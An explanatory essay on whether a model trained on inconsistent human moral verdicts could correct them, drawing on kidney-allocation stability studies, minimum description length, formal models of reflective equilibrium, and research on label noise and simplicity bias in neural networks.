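# Can a learned model correct inconsistent moral judgments by making them coherent?

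## What would it mean for a learner to correct the people it learned from?

People's moral judgments conflict. Someone may condemn an act on Monday and excuse it on Thursday, and two careful people may disagree about who should get a scarce organ. Moral philosophers work on such conflicts with a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises particular judgments and general principles in light of each other until they fit. A related problem arises in machine learning, because a compact model trained to reproduce thousands of human moral judgments cannot match all of them. Where its judgments differ from those of the people it learned from, it may be correcting their mistakes or only making their opinions more consistent.

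A verdict here is a judgment about a particular case. A set of verdicts is more coherent the less its members contradict each other and the more each one is supported by the others or could be predicted from them. Coherence pressure is anything in a learning process that favours outputs that fit together over outputs that fit each training example separately.

Suppose a volunteer has to say which of two patients should get the one available kidney. She knows how many decades of life each would gain and how many children depend on each. These are her verdicts over one week, next to the answers of a simple rule that chooses the patient with more dependent children or, if the numbers are equal, the one who would gain more decades.

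| Day | Patient A | Patient B | Her verdict | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 decade, 2 children | 2 decades, 0 children | A | A |
| Monday | 1 decade, 1 child | 2 decades, 0 children | A | A |
| Tuesday | 2 decades, 1 child | 1 decade, 1 child | A | A |
| Tuesday | 1 decade, 0 children | 2 decades, 2 children | B | B |
| Wednesday | 1 decade, 2 children | 2 decades, 1 child | A | A |
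| Thursday | 1 decade, 2 children | 2 decades, 0 children | B | A |
| Thursday | 2 decades, 1 child | 2 decades, 2 children | A | B |

The rule matches five of her seven verdicts. A learner that adopts it rejects the other two, including a Thursday verdict that reversed her Monday verdict on the same pair. Whether this corrects her depends on why she reversed it. She may have been tired, or she may have thought again about the lost decade and changed her mind for a reason, or known something about the last patient that the table leaves out.

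### Four things called inconsistency

Her Monday and Thursday answers are inconsistent in the simplest way, because she judged the same case differently on two occasions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They gave people 60 pairs of kidney patients to choose between in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They hid six repeated pairs among them and shuffled the layout so that nobody would recognise them. In the larger of their two studies, people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time, on average, on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86–88% of the time on contested pairs. Only 5 of 52 people never changed their choice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study on 404 people in *Moral Change or Noise?* and found that answers changed 6–20% of the time. People also change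 their answers to philosophers' dilemmas. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, and asked again about a week later. On the footbridge dilemma (push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley) 10% switched sides, and on another dilemma 20% did.

Both kidney studies estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and people changed their answers most often when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since people took longer on the contested pairs when they departed from their usual choice.

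A mistake is systematic error if it follows a pattern that a learner could predict from the case, and so learn as a rule. Otherwise it is random error. Flips on close calls look mostly random in this sense, because a learner can predict that a close call is likely to flip but not which way it will go on a given day.

Wording can change people's moral judgments. In the best-known example, a disease will kill 600 people, and one programme saves 200 of them for certain while another offers a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. 72% of people chose the certain programme when its outcome was described as 200 people being saved, but 22% did when it was described as 400 people dying. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 109 articles on such effects. In studies that showed each wording to a different group, the average effect was half a standard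 deviation, or about a fifth of one after correcting for publication bias.

Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that at least one verdict in such a pair must be wrong, though the conflict does not show which. She estimates the share of people whose verdict depends on the wording by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups is not the chance that a given person would switch. This objection has merit, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out, so the difference is only a lower bound on the share who would switch. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people under both versions in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgments had grown stronger.

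A learner can learn a wording effect as a systematic pattern if its data include the text of each question. If the data describe each case only by its outcomes, the same case appears with contradictory answers, and the effect looks like noise.

People can also judge two different cases differently when they would not defend any difference between them as morally relevant. In Demaree-Cotton's example, someone who thinks it wrong to turn a trolley onto one person to save five is committed to the same verdict when a speaker with a Scottish accent describes the case. Most real examples are harder, because a person whose verdicts are challenged can either give one up or name a difference that matters. For instance, she can consistently break one promise and keep another if keeping the first would cause great harm. A learner may have only a record of her verdicts, which does not show how she would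 respond to the challenge.

Two people can disagree without either contradicting themselves. The conflict appears when someone pools their answers to fit a single model. Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to people's answers and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 74%. So people seem to disagree with themselves almost as much as with others, but the comparison is rough. An imaginary judge who applied one fixed rule without error reached only about 88% on the same measure, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. The models of different people also drew on all of each person's sessions, which makes them more stable, so the true gap is probably wider.

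### Measuring compactness

A compact model takes less space to state than the verdicts it reproduces. The minimum description length principle, from information theory, makes this exact. In the basic version that *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out, the best model is the one with the smallest value of

L(model) + L(data given model)

where the first term is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the second is the number needed to state the data with the model's help. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the principle as a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation.

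A session in the kidney studies produces 60 verdicts. Each is a choice between two patients, so listing them takes 60 bits. A rule that checks four features in a fixed order and decides by the first one on which the patients differ takes only about 8.6 bits. Four features have 24 possible orders, so recording the order takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Recording whether each feature counts for or against a patient takes one more bit per feature, which adds 4 bits.

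Suppose the rule gets 54 of the 60 verdicts right. Stating how many exceptions there are, from none to 60, takes log₂ 61, or 5.9 bits. Stating which six they are takes log₂ of the number of ways to pick 6 items from 60, or 25.6 bits. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* gives this code length for such a selection. Including the rule itself, the total is about 40 bits, a third less than the list.

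A rule saves bits only when it covers a fair number of verdicts. By the same method, the volunteer's rule and its two exceptions take 10.4 bits, while a plain list of her verdicts takes 7, so her week's verdicts alone would not have justified the rule. With 60 verdicts, the four-feature rule and its exceptions take fewer bits than a list until there are 15 exceptions, a quarter of the set.

The two-part description preserves every verdict, including the exceptions, so it hasn't corrected anyone yet. Correction happens when someone discards the list of exceptions and applies the rule to those six cases too. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether Occam-style reasoning applies to large neural networks, which have room to memorise everything they are trained on.

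### The hope, and an old precedent

The hope is that the truth follows a pattern and people's errors are scattered, so that a model too short to store the errors learns the pattern and becomes more accurate than its teachers. Suppose a simple rule is true and the volunteer applies it correctly nine times in ten, making her mistakes at random. Given enough of her verdicts, the shortest description of them is the rule plus a list of her mistakes. A learner that finds the rule gets every case right, even though its only teacher was wrong a tenth of the time.

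Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reviewed five psychology studies with a similar result. In each, researchers fitted a weighted sum to a judge's own predictions, and the sum then predicted more accurately than the judge. In one study, students' predictions of other students' grades correlated .33 with the real grades on average, while the predictions of the models fitted to those students correlated .50. The usual explanation was that the model captures the judge's underlying policy and leaves out the variation caused by context and distraction.

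But Dawes also found that random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, as long as each feature kept its direction, and that equal weights did better. So most of the gain came from combining the features the same way every time. The judges supplied the knowledge of which features matter and in which direction, which is often what people dispute in moral cases.

The gains are also modest. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that the model was more accurate than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of .07 in correlation. In the four tasks where accuracy was measured against someone's opinion, the average gain was .03, with a confidence interval from −.19 to .25. Making moral judgments is more like those four tasks than like predicting grades.

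Kaufmann and Wittmann work with an equation that separates the sources of a judge's accuracy:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₛ²)·√(1 − Rₑ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the features can predict the truth, and Rₛ measures how well such a sum can predict the judge's answers. G is the agreement between those two sums, and C measures what the judge gets right that neither sum captures. If we replace the judge with her model, the sum that predicts her answers, the correlation with the truth becomes G·Rₑ. Suppose G is .9 and Rₑ and Rₛ are both .8. If C is zero, the judge scores .58 and her model scores .72. If C is .5, the judge scores .76 and the model still scores .72, so replacing her lowers the correlation.

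### Where the hope fails

A low G means that the error is patterned. Suppose that in all six exceptions among the 60 verdicts, the judge passed over a patient with a foreign surname. A clause that marks such patients down takes perhaps 6 bits and removes the 25.6 bits used to list the exceptions, so the total drops from 40 bits to about 20. The prejudice is now part of the shortest description, and compression can't distinguish it from a principle. If the judge sometimes treated such patients fairly, the learner's rule will be more consistently prejudiced than she was.

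A high C means that the exceptions were correct. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney cases, and half of them used thresholds or treated the features in other non-linear ways. If someone thinks waiting time matters only after several years, their judgments will look erratic under a model that gives every year equal weight. The interviewers want a model to ignore noise in how people apply well-considered rules and keep the nuance of the rules, but verdicts aren't labelled as noise or nuance.

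The form of a model can determine whether it seems to correct experts' errors or to miss their insight. Dawes reports a study in which loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly more accurately than models of their own judgments, 74% against 72%. The officers seemed to have insight that the models had missed. But after another psychologist rescaled the financial ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

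That argument could be settled because firms either go bankrupt or they don't. No later event reveals who should have had the kidney, and there may be no fact to reveal. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a correct verdict matches those truths, and a learner could in principle be right where all its teachers were wrong. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Some take moral claims to express attitudes, some hold that they are true only relative to a person or a culture, and constructivists hold that moral truth depends on the outcome of a suitable procedure of reasoning. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but always fail to, because the facts do not exist.

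Most of these views leave room for mistakes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Quasi-realists, who start from attitudes but keep ordinary talk of moral truth, can also use "correct" in this sense. So at least one of the volunteer's contradictory answers was mistaken. A realist would say she was wrong about who should get the kidney, while many anti-realists would say she fell short of the standards she would accept on reflection. Even on the anti-realist view, a learner could help her by recovering those standards from her inconsistent answers. On close calls, though, there may be no standard to recover. The kidney study of 404 people raises the possibility that some of those whose answers kept shifting had not yet formed a preference, in which case a compact rule would give them a view they never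 had.

The two views differ most when people disagree. If there is an independent truth about a case, at most one of two opposed verdicts is right, and pooling many people's answers might help to find it. If moral truth is relative to each person's standards, both verdicts may be right, and a single model fitted to both people yields a compromise that neither accepts. Philosophers disagree in the same way about what reflective equilibrium delivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites David Brink for the view that the method can give evidence of objective moral truth, whereas John Rawls, who proposed it for moral philosophy, called it "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truth.

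## How does reflective equilibrium turn conflicting judgments into a consistent view?

Rawls took the method from Nelson Goodman, who used it in 1955 to explain what justifies the rules of logic. On Goodman's view, people give up a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. He conceded that this looks circular, since the rules justify the inferences and the inferences justify the rules. But he called the circle "a virtuous one" (quoted in *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel's 2023 dissertation on the method), because the agreement people reach by adjusting rules and inferences to each other justifies both.

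Rawls applied this to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. A person begins with considered judgments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as judgments made in circumstances appropriate for moral deliberation. Rawls excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Usually no set of principles yields all the remaining judgments, so at each conflict the person has to change either the principle or the judgment. Rawls acknowledged that people may want to change even their considered judgments once they see the principles behind them (quoted in Eggleston 2010, *Practical Equilibrium*).

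In a narrow equilibrium, a person's verdicts only have to fit her principles, while in a wide one they both also have to fit her background theories, such as her beliefs about what fairness is for or how people come to hold their moral views. The difference matters for systematic errors. A judge who consistently gives lower priority to kidney patients with foreign surnames could reach a narrow equilibrium with that prejudice as one of her principles. In a wide equilibrium, the principle would also have to fit her belief that a surname has no bearing on who deserves treatment.

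### A version that a computer can run

None of this determines which side to change. Critics have complained for decades that the method is too vague to rule anything out. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a formal model in which every step follows a rule.

The model starts from a fixed list of sentences about a topic, together with their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, which can be verdicts or general claims. Her theory is a second set of sentences, her principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The theory must always be consistent. Her commitments may conflict through the arguments, but they may never include both a sentence and its negation.

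Three aims pull on this pair. Account is the fit between the commitments and the content of the theory. Systematicity favours a theory with few principles and many consequences. Faithfulness keeps the current commitments close to the ones the person started with. Each aim has a score of at most 1:

A = 1 − (d/n)²

S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)²

F = 1 − (d₀/n)²

Here n is the number of sentences, not counting negations. For account, d adds 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every consequence of the theory that the person hasn't accepted. For systematicity, p is the number of principles and m the number of sentences in the theory's content. For faithfulness, d₀ adds 1 for every starting commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, while new commitments cost nothing. The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

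Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The person first holds her commitments fixed and adopts whichever consistent theory gives the highest Z. She then holds that theory fixed and adopts whichever commitments give the highest Z. She repeats these two steps, breaking ties at random. Since neither step can lower Z and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, the process must stop at a fixed point, where neither step changes anything.

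A fixed point need not have the highest score available, because each move changes either the theory or the commitments, not both. Beisbart and colleagues call a state a full equilibrium only if it has the highest score and its theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. When they ran the process from 500 random starting points on a seven-sentence example, it reached a highest-scoring state 95% of the time, and 75% of those states were full equilibria.

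### How a verdict gets reversed

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Someone holds three moral judgments. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The example also includes the principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second.

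With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the main candidates score as follows.

| Theory | Commitments | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three verdicts themselves | The three verdicts | .994 | .750 | 1 | .909 |
| The principle | The three verdicts | .894 | 1 | 1 | .942 |
| The principle | The principle and all three verdicts | .938 | 1 | 1 | .966 |
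| The principle | The principle, with no view on the switch | .994 | 1 | .938 | .991 |
| The principle | The principle, with the switch verdict reversed | 1 | 1 | .938 | .994 |

The first move compares the top two rows. A theory that only lists the verdicts fits them better, but it needs three principles to do what the other does with one, so the person adopts the other. The second move compares the remaining rows. Keeping the switch verdict lowers account, and reversing it lowers faithfulness by the same amount. Account has the larger weight, so the person reverses the verdict and holds that the bystander must not touch the switch. If faithfulness had outweighed account, she would have kept the verdict alongside a theory that contradicts it.

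Her three original verdicts did not contradict each other. The process overturned one because no single principle on the list implied all three, so the quality of the result depends on the list. Suppose the list also had a principle that permits redirecting an existing threat but forbids creating a new one, and that this principle implied all three verdicts. The process would select it in the first move, no verdict would need reversing, and Z would reach its maximum of 1.

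The model can also resolve contradictions. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, the person starts with four commitments, one of which contradicts another. One principle covers three of the four, so the process drops the fourth.

### How often it works

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model on a much larger scale in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They generated 200 random argument structures of six to nine sentences and combined them with random starting commitments, 36 sets of weights and four variants of the model, which gave 576,000 set-ups (*Introduction*). About 55% of the sets of starting commitments were already consistent.

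The chapter *Consistency* reports that, in the original model, only 45.7% of the end points reached from inconsistent starts were consistent, and about 4% of those reached from consistent starts had become inconsistent. Even among the highest-scoring states for inconsistent starts, only half were consistent, so the search procedure is not the main reason the rate is low. A variant that revises the position on one sentence at a time had a similar rate, 44.8%, so the result does not depend on the unrealistic assumption that a person can survey every possible theory at each step.

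The weights matter far more. Two of the variants replace the squares in the formulas with plain distances, so that bringing a commitment into line with the theory always gains a fixed amount of account and loses a fixed amount of faithfulness. In those variants the process removes every inconsistency if account has more weight than faithfulness, and none if it has less. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to the same study, proves the stronger result that all the highest-scoring states are full equilibria when account outweighs faithfulness. The original model changes in the same direction, but more gradually. Of the 36 sets of weights, 16 favour account over faithfulness, 16 do the reverse and four are neutral, so the 45.7% figure reflects that selection as much as the method. Freivogel and Cacean decline to draw a general conclusion about how well the model performs.

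Freivogel found the same dependence in the original model in simulations for his dissertation. On average, 74% of the end points with the highest available score were full equilibria when account outweighed faithfulness, compared with 13% when it did not.

Critics have long objected that the method is too conservative and lets people organize their prejudices without giving them up. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of starting commitments that implies the rest and accepts whatever follows from it. The other keeps the starting commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. He ran 11,250 set-ups with two sets of weights. With one set, the model moved less from its starting point than the first procedure and preserved inconsistencies more often than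 the second. With the other, which put most of the weight on account and systematicity, it outperformed both.

This answers the objection that the method cannot change people's views very much. It doesn't show that the changes are improvements, because the model doesn't represent whether a starting commitment was worth keeping. The model gives all starting commitments equal weight, whether the person is certain of them or barely believes them.

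Two people with different starting points may also reach different views. In his study of convergence, Freivogel generated 13,000 structures of seven sentences and two random starting points for each. In 2,444 of these pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) the two equilibria were the same. Freivogel also used a looser test, whether the two people's views could be combined without contradiction. The share of pairs that passed rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. But 17% of the pairs that began compatible became incompatible, because each person moved to a simple theory that excluded the other's.

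The share of pairs that ended in agreement rose from 15% to 34% when the weight on systematicity rose from 0.10 to 0.55. Freivogel attributes this to the demand for simple theories, which reduces the number of possible end points. So at least part of the agreement comes from a shared preference for simple theories, and whether that preference leads towards the truth is a separate question.

Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each of 30 structures. In the median structure, 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different ones. The method rules out most combinations of verdicts, but it doesn't settle any individual verdict for everyone, because in every structure, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation appeared in another.

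Real people don't start at random, and a shared upbringing should make agreement more likely than it was here. But seven sentences is very few. Freivogel mentions a real application with more than a hundred elements and expects such cases to have many more possible outcomes. In a separate model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, guaranteed that each member of a community would reach an equilibrium, yet still found it surprisingly hard for the community to settle on a small number of them.

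### Replacing the weights with probabilities

*Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* (Finnur Dellsén, 2024) offers an account that doesn't use weights. This has some appeal, since so much depends on the weights and nobody knows how to set them. Dellsén distinguishes how confident a person is in a claim from whether she accepts it. She is in equilibrium when she accepts, or is prepared to accept, exactly what follows from the maximally comprehensive theory that is most probable by her own degrees of confidence.

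Suppose someone divides her confidence among three complete views about the trolley cases: 40% that turning the trolley and pushing the man are both wrong, 35% that only pushing is wrong, and 25% that both are permissible. In equilibrium she accepts the first view because it is the most probable of the three. She therefore accepts that turning the trolley is wrong, although she is 60% confident that it is permissible. This happens because she must accept one complete view. The formal model can also overturn a judgment for the sake of a larger view, but there the cause is a preference for simple theories.

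In Dellsén's account, simplicity and closeness to the starting point can matter only through the person's degrees of confidence. This brings the account close to the minimum description length principle. If a theory's code length is −log₂ of its probability, and the data's code length given the theory is −log₂ of their probability given that theory, then the theory with the shortest total length is also the most probable one given the data. The person no longer has to set three weights, but she does have to know how probable she finds whole moral outlooks, and few people could say.

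### What a trained network has in place of the three aims

Suppose a neural network is trained on a large set of human verdicts. Faithfulness corresponds to the training loss, which penalises outputs that differ from those verdicts. Systematicity corresponds to whatever favours simple functions, such as a penalty on large weights or the simplicity bias of the training process.

Account has a less interesting counterpart. If the network's theory is the function it computes and its commitments are its outputs, the two always match, so account is constant. That leaves a trade-off between simplicity and closeness to the labels, which is how machine learning researchers ordinarily describe fitting data with a penalty for complexity. In the trolley example, optimizing this reduced score still reverses the switch verdict as long as systematicity has more than a quarter of the weight of faithfulness.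 So the formal model and ordinary training can both favor revising a stray verdict for the same kind of reason.

A person can read a principle, notice that it would permit something terrible, and reject it before any such case comes up. The function a network learns is stored in its weights, which people can't read this way. A language model can state a principle when asked, but that statement is just another output, and training with a loss that scores one example at a time doesn't involve comparing it with the model's verdicts. Methods that search for mutually consistent answers add such a comparison.

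A network also cannot revise the judgments it is trained on. In the formal model, once the person reverses a verdict, her next theory has to fit the reversed verdict. In ordinary training the labels stay fixed, and even if the network fails to reproduce one, every pass through the data still pushes its output toward that label. Training comes closer to mutual adjustment if someone replaces doubtful labels with the network's own outputs and retrains it, though the network can then be trained on its own mistakes.

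The labels are not considered judgments either, unless someone filters them, which is difficult. Haste did not seem to explain the reversals in the kidney studies, so discarding quick answers would still have left many of them in the data. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that strong filtering is unnecessary, and that it is better to assess doubtful commitments as part of the process. Their defence relies on the holistic and social sides of the method, in which people can examine a suspect verdict and discuss it with others. A network that only fits labels does neither, so it depends more on the filter than a person does.

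In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), Matthew Brophy argues that wide reflective equilibrium is a good framework for understanding how developers align language models with human values. He pays particular attention to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and a model criticises and revises its own answers in light of them, producing data for further training. Brophy thinks this process is structurally similar to reflective equilibrium, but that current practice does too little to revise the principles in light of judgments.

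The proposal does supply the readable principles that an ordinary network lacks, but the trolley example shows how much the missing direction matters. Given the longer list, which includes the principle about redirecting threats, the process on its own chooses that principle and keeps all three verdicts. If a developer instead writes in the other principle, that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, and revises the verdicts to fit, the switch verdict flips. If the developer later checks the principles against the revised verdicts, the bad choice stays, with a score of .996 where 1 was available. It fits perfectly because the revision removed the one verdict that counted against it.

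Revising the principles therefore helps only if someone keeps the original verdicts and consults them again. Developers can do that, and can also bring in background theories and outside critics. Any equilibrium then belongs to the developers and the people they consult, and the trained model is a record of it. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but the model is not correcting its teachers by itself.

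The formal model does not cover direct contradictions, because the commitments may never contain both a sentence and its negation. The kidney volunteer could not enter both her Monday verdict and her Thursday verdict on the same pair of patients, so she would have to choose between them before the process began. A network receives both verdicts as labels for the same input, so the conflict has to be handled during training.

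## What do neural networks do with contradictory training labels?

Ordinary training doesn't make a network choose between the kidney volunteer's Monday and Thursday answers about the same pair of patients.

Networks that classify cases usually train on cross-entropy loss, which charges the model −log₂ of the probability it gave to each label in the data. Suppose a share q of the labels on one input are A and the rest are B, and the model gives A the probability p. The average loss on that input, and the slope of that loss, are

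L(p) = −q·log₂ p − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − p)

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p·(1 − p)·ln 2)

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. For the volunteer's repeated pair, the lowest loss is one bit per verdict, at p = 50%. A model that gave Monday's answer a probability of 90% would have a loss of 1.7 bits per verdict. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) splits the same loss into the uncertainty in the labels themselves, which no model can reduce, and a penalty for departing from the labels' true shares.

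Training reproduces a literal contradiction in the labels, but someone can resolve it afterwards by using only the model's top answer. If a person picks patient A on 87% of repeats, the top answer is A every time. Whoever reads the output this way is taking a majority vote of the labels, which doesn't work when they split evenly.

Other cases push a model to resolve a conflict between labels. For example, a model might register only which patient has more children. The numbers differ in six of the volunteer's seven verdicts, and she chose the patient with more children in four of those six. The model has to give the same probability in all six, and its loss is lowest when it gives the patient with more children 67%. Its top answer then contradicts both of her Thursday verdicts, because those cases share a feature with the four where she chose the patient with more children.

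A model with enough capacity to treat each pair separately outputs 50% for the repeated pair and the volunteer's actual answer for every other pair, including her odd choice on Thursday of the patient with fewer children. It corrects none of her verdicts, but its loss on the six is lower, at 2 bits compared with 5.5 for the model that looks only at children. A network will correct the volunteer only if its size or training prevents it from treating every pair separately.

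### Memorising and learning patterns

Neural networks are usually large enough to learn labels that follow no consistent rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the labels in a standard set of small photographs in ten categories with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) learned all of them. It scored 9.8% on new photographs, where guessing scores 10%. Another network learned 95% of a million random labels across 1,000 categories. When only some of the labels were random, networks still learned all the labels, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share that were random.

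Moral datasets are small compared with what language models can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A million choices between two patients contain at most a million bits, so about 280,000 parameters could store them all. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured a much lower capacity, about 0.8 bits per parameter, in a different family of models. At that capacity, storing the choices would take about 1.3 million parameters, and current language models have billions.

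Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on text memorise it until they reach capacity, then begin to replace memorised details with reusable patterns. Large language models reach that point during their initial training because they train on far more text than they can store. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes that training as compression that keeps only the information relevant to the model's objective. A set of moral verdicts added later would not fill the model by itself. Limited capacity can therefore force verdicts to cohere if the model is tiny or must also store a great deal of other data, but a developer who fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand verdicts shouldn't count on it.

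The order in which networks learn is more helpful. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on images after corrupting 20% to 80% of the training data. When the corruption consisted of random labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

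According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), this happens because inconsistent labels push the network's weights in directions that partly cancel, while examples that share a pattern push them in the same direction. Suppose, for example, that 100 cases share a feature, and that 90 of them are labeled A and the other 10 are mislabeled B. Under cross-entropy, each label pushes the model's score for A by the difference between the label (1 for A, 0 for B) and the current probability of A. If that probability starts at .5, a weight that affects all 100 cases gets 90 pushes of .5 in one direction and 10 in the other, for a net push of 40, compared with .5 for a weight that affects only one case.

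The shared weight therefore moves much faster at first. Once the probability reaches .9, the pushes on it cancel, because the 90 correct labels each push with a force of .1 and the 10 mistaken labels each push the other way with a force of .9. Each mistaken label still pushes with a force of .9 on the weights that affect only its own case, so from then on the network mostly memorizes the mistakes.

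Early stopping means ending training before that happens. Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes helped networks that had no other protection against overfitting. Arpit and colleagues also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Of their methods, it was the most effective at slowing memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real ones. Making the network smaller was less reliable. On handwritten digits, noisier data required a larger network, perhaps because the extra capacity let it store the noise without disturbing the pattern.

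Developers normally decide when to stop training by watching accuracy on held-out labels. Those labels can be clean in image recognition, but in moral judgment they are also human verdicts, with the same kinds of error as the training set. Random errors in the held-out verdicts shouldn't matter much, because they affect every model's score in the same way and accuracy still peaks at the same point. But if a prejudice runs through both sets, a model that has learned it scores higher on the held-out verdicts, so the developer would keep training until the model had learned it.

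### How much error a network can absorb

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) provides the most striking evidence that networks can correct for wrong labels. For every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, the researchers added 100 copies with random labels. About 11 of every 101 labels were therefore correct, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random. A network trained on this data still identified more than 90% of new digits correctly. In a similar test using photographs in ten categories, with ten random labels for each correct one, accuracy was above 85%.

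Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images many times with different labels, so much of this training set was literally contradictory. At the lowest loss, a network gives the correct digit a probability of about 11% and each of the others about 10%. This barely resolves the contradictions, but the top answer is right. The network could not have found it by counting the labels on each image separately, because the correct digit leads by only one label on average, while chance shifts each count by about three. It must have combined weak evidence from thousands of images that look alike. Such pooling could also correct a person's scattered mistakes.

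The pooling takes a lot of data. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed 10,000.

Rolnick and colleagues then made one wrong digit more common than the others among the incorrect labels. The networks still performed well until that digit was nearly as common as the right one. But in all these experiments the errors depended at most on which digit the image showed, never on the particular image. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) separates such errors from those that depend on the features of the case, which seem harder to fix. A judge who passes over patients with foreign surnames makes errors of the second kind, which may be more typical. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that much of machine learning treats labelling error as random, although research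 in other fields has long suggested that it often follows a pattern.

### Why networks favour simple functions

A network that can memorise anything still has to give some answer on new cases, and a vast number of functions fit its training data equally well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied how it ends up with one of them in a setting small enough to measure. They used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ functions. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell off exponentially with its complexity:

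P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is roughly the compressed length of the function's list of outputs, and a and b are constants. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so almost all functions are complex. In an ordinary network, the bias towards simple functions is just about strong enough to offset this, so even before training, simple functions as a group come up at a similar rate to complex ones.

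Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. A learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the training data would do no better than chance. The ordinary network did far better than guessing when the target function was simple, and it typically found a function simpler than the target. When the researchers weakened the bias toward simple functions by spreading out the initial weights, the network still fitted the training data perfectly but did much worse on simple targets. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

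They also limited capacity by excluding every function above a chosen complexity. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. Accuracy was highest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further steadily reduced the accuracy of the learner that chose at random, but hardly affected the ordinary network, which was already biased away from needlessly complex functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes this bias towards simple functions as a recurring theme of recent research on large networks.

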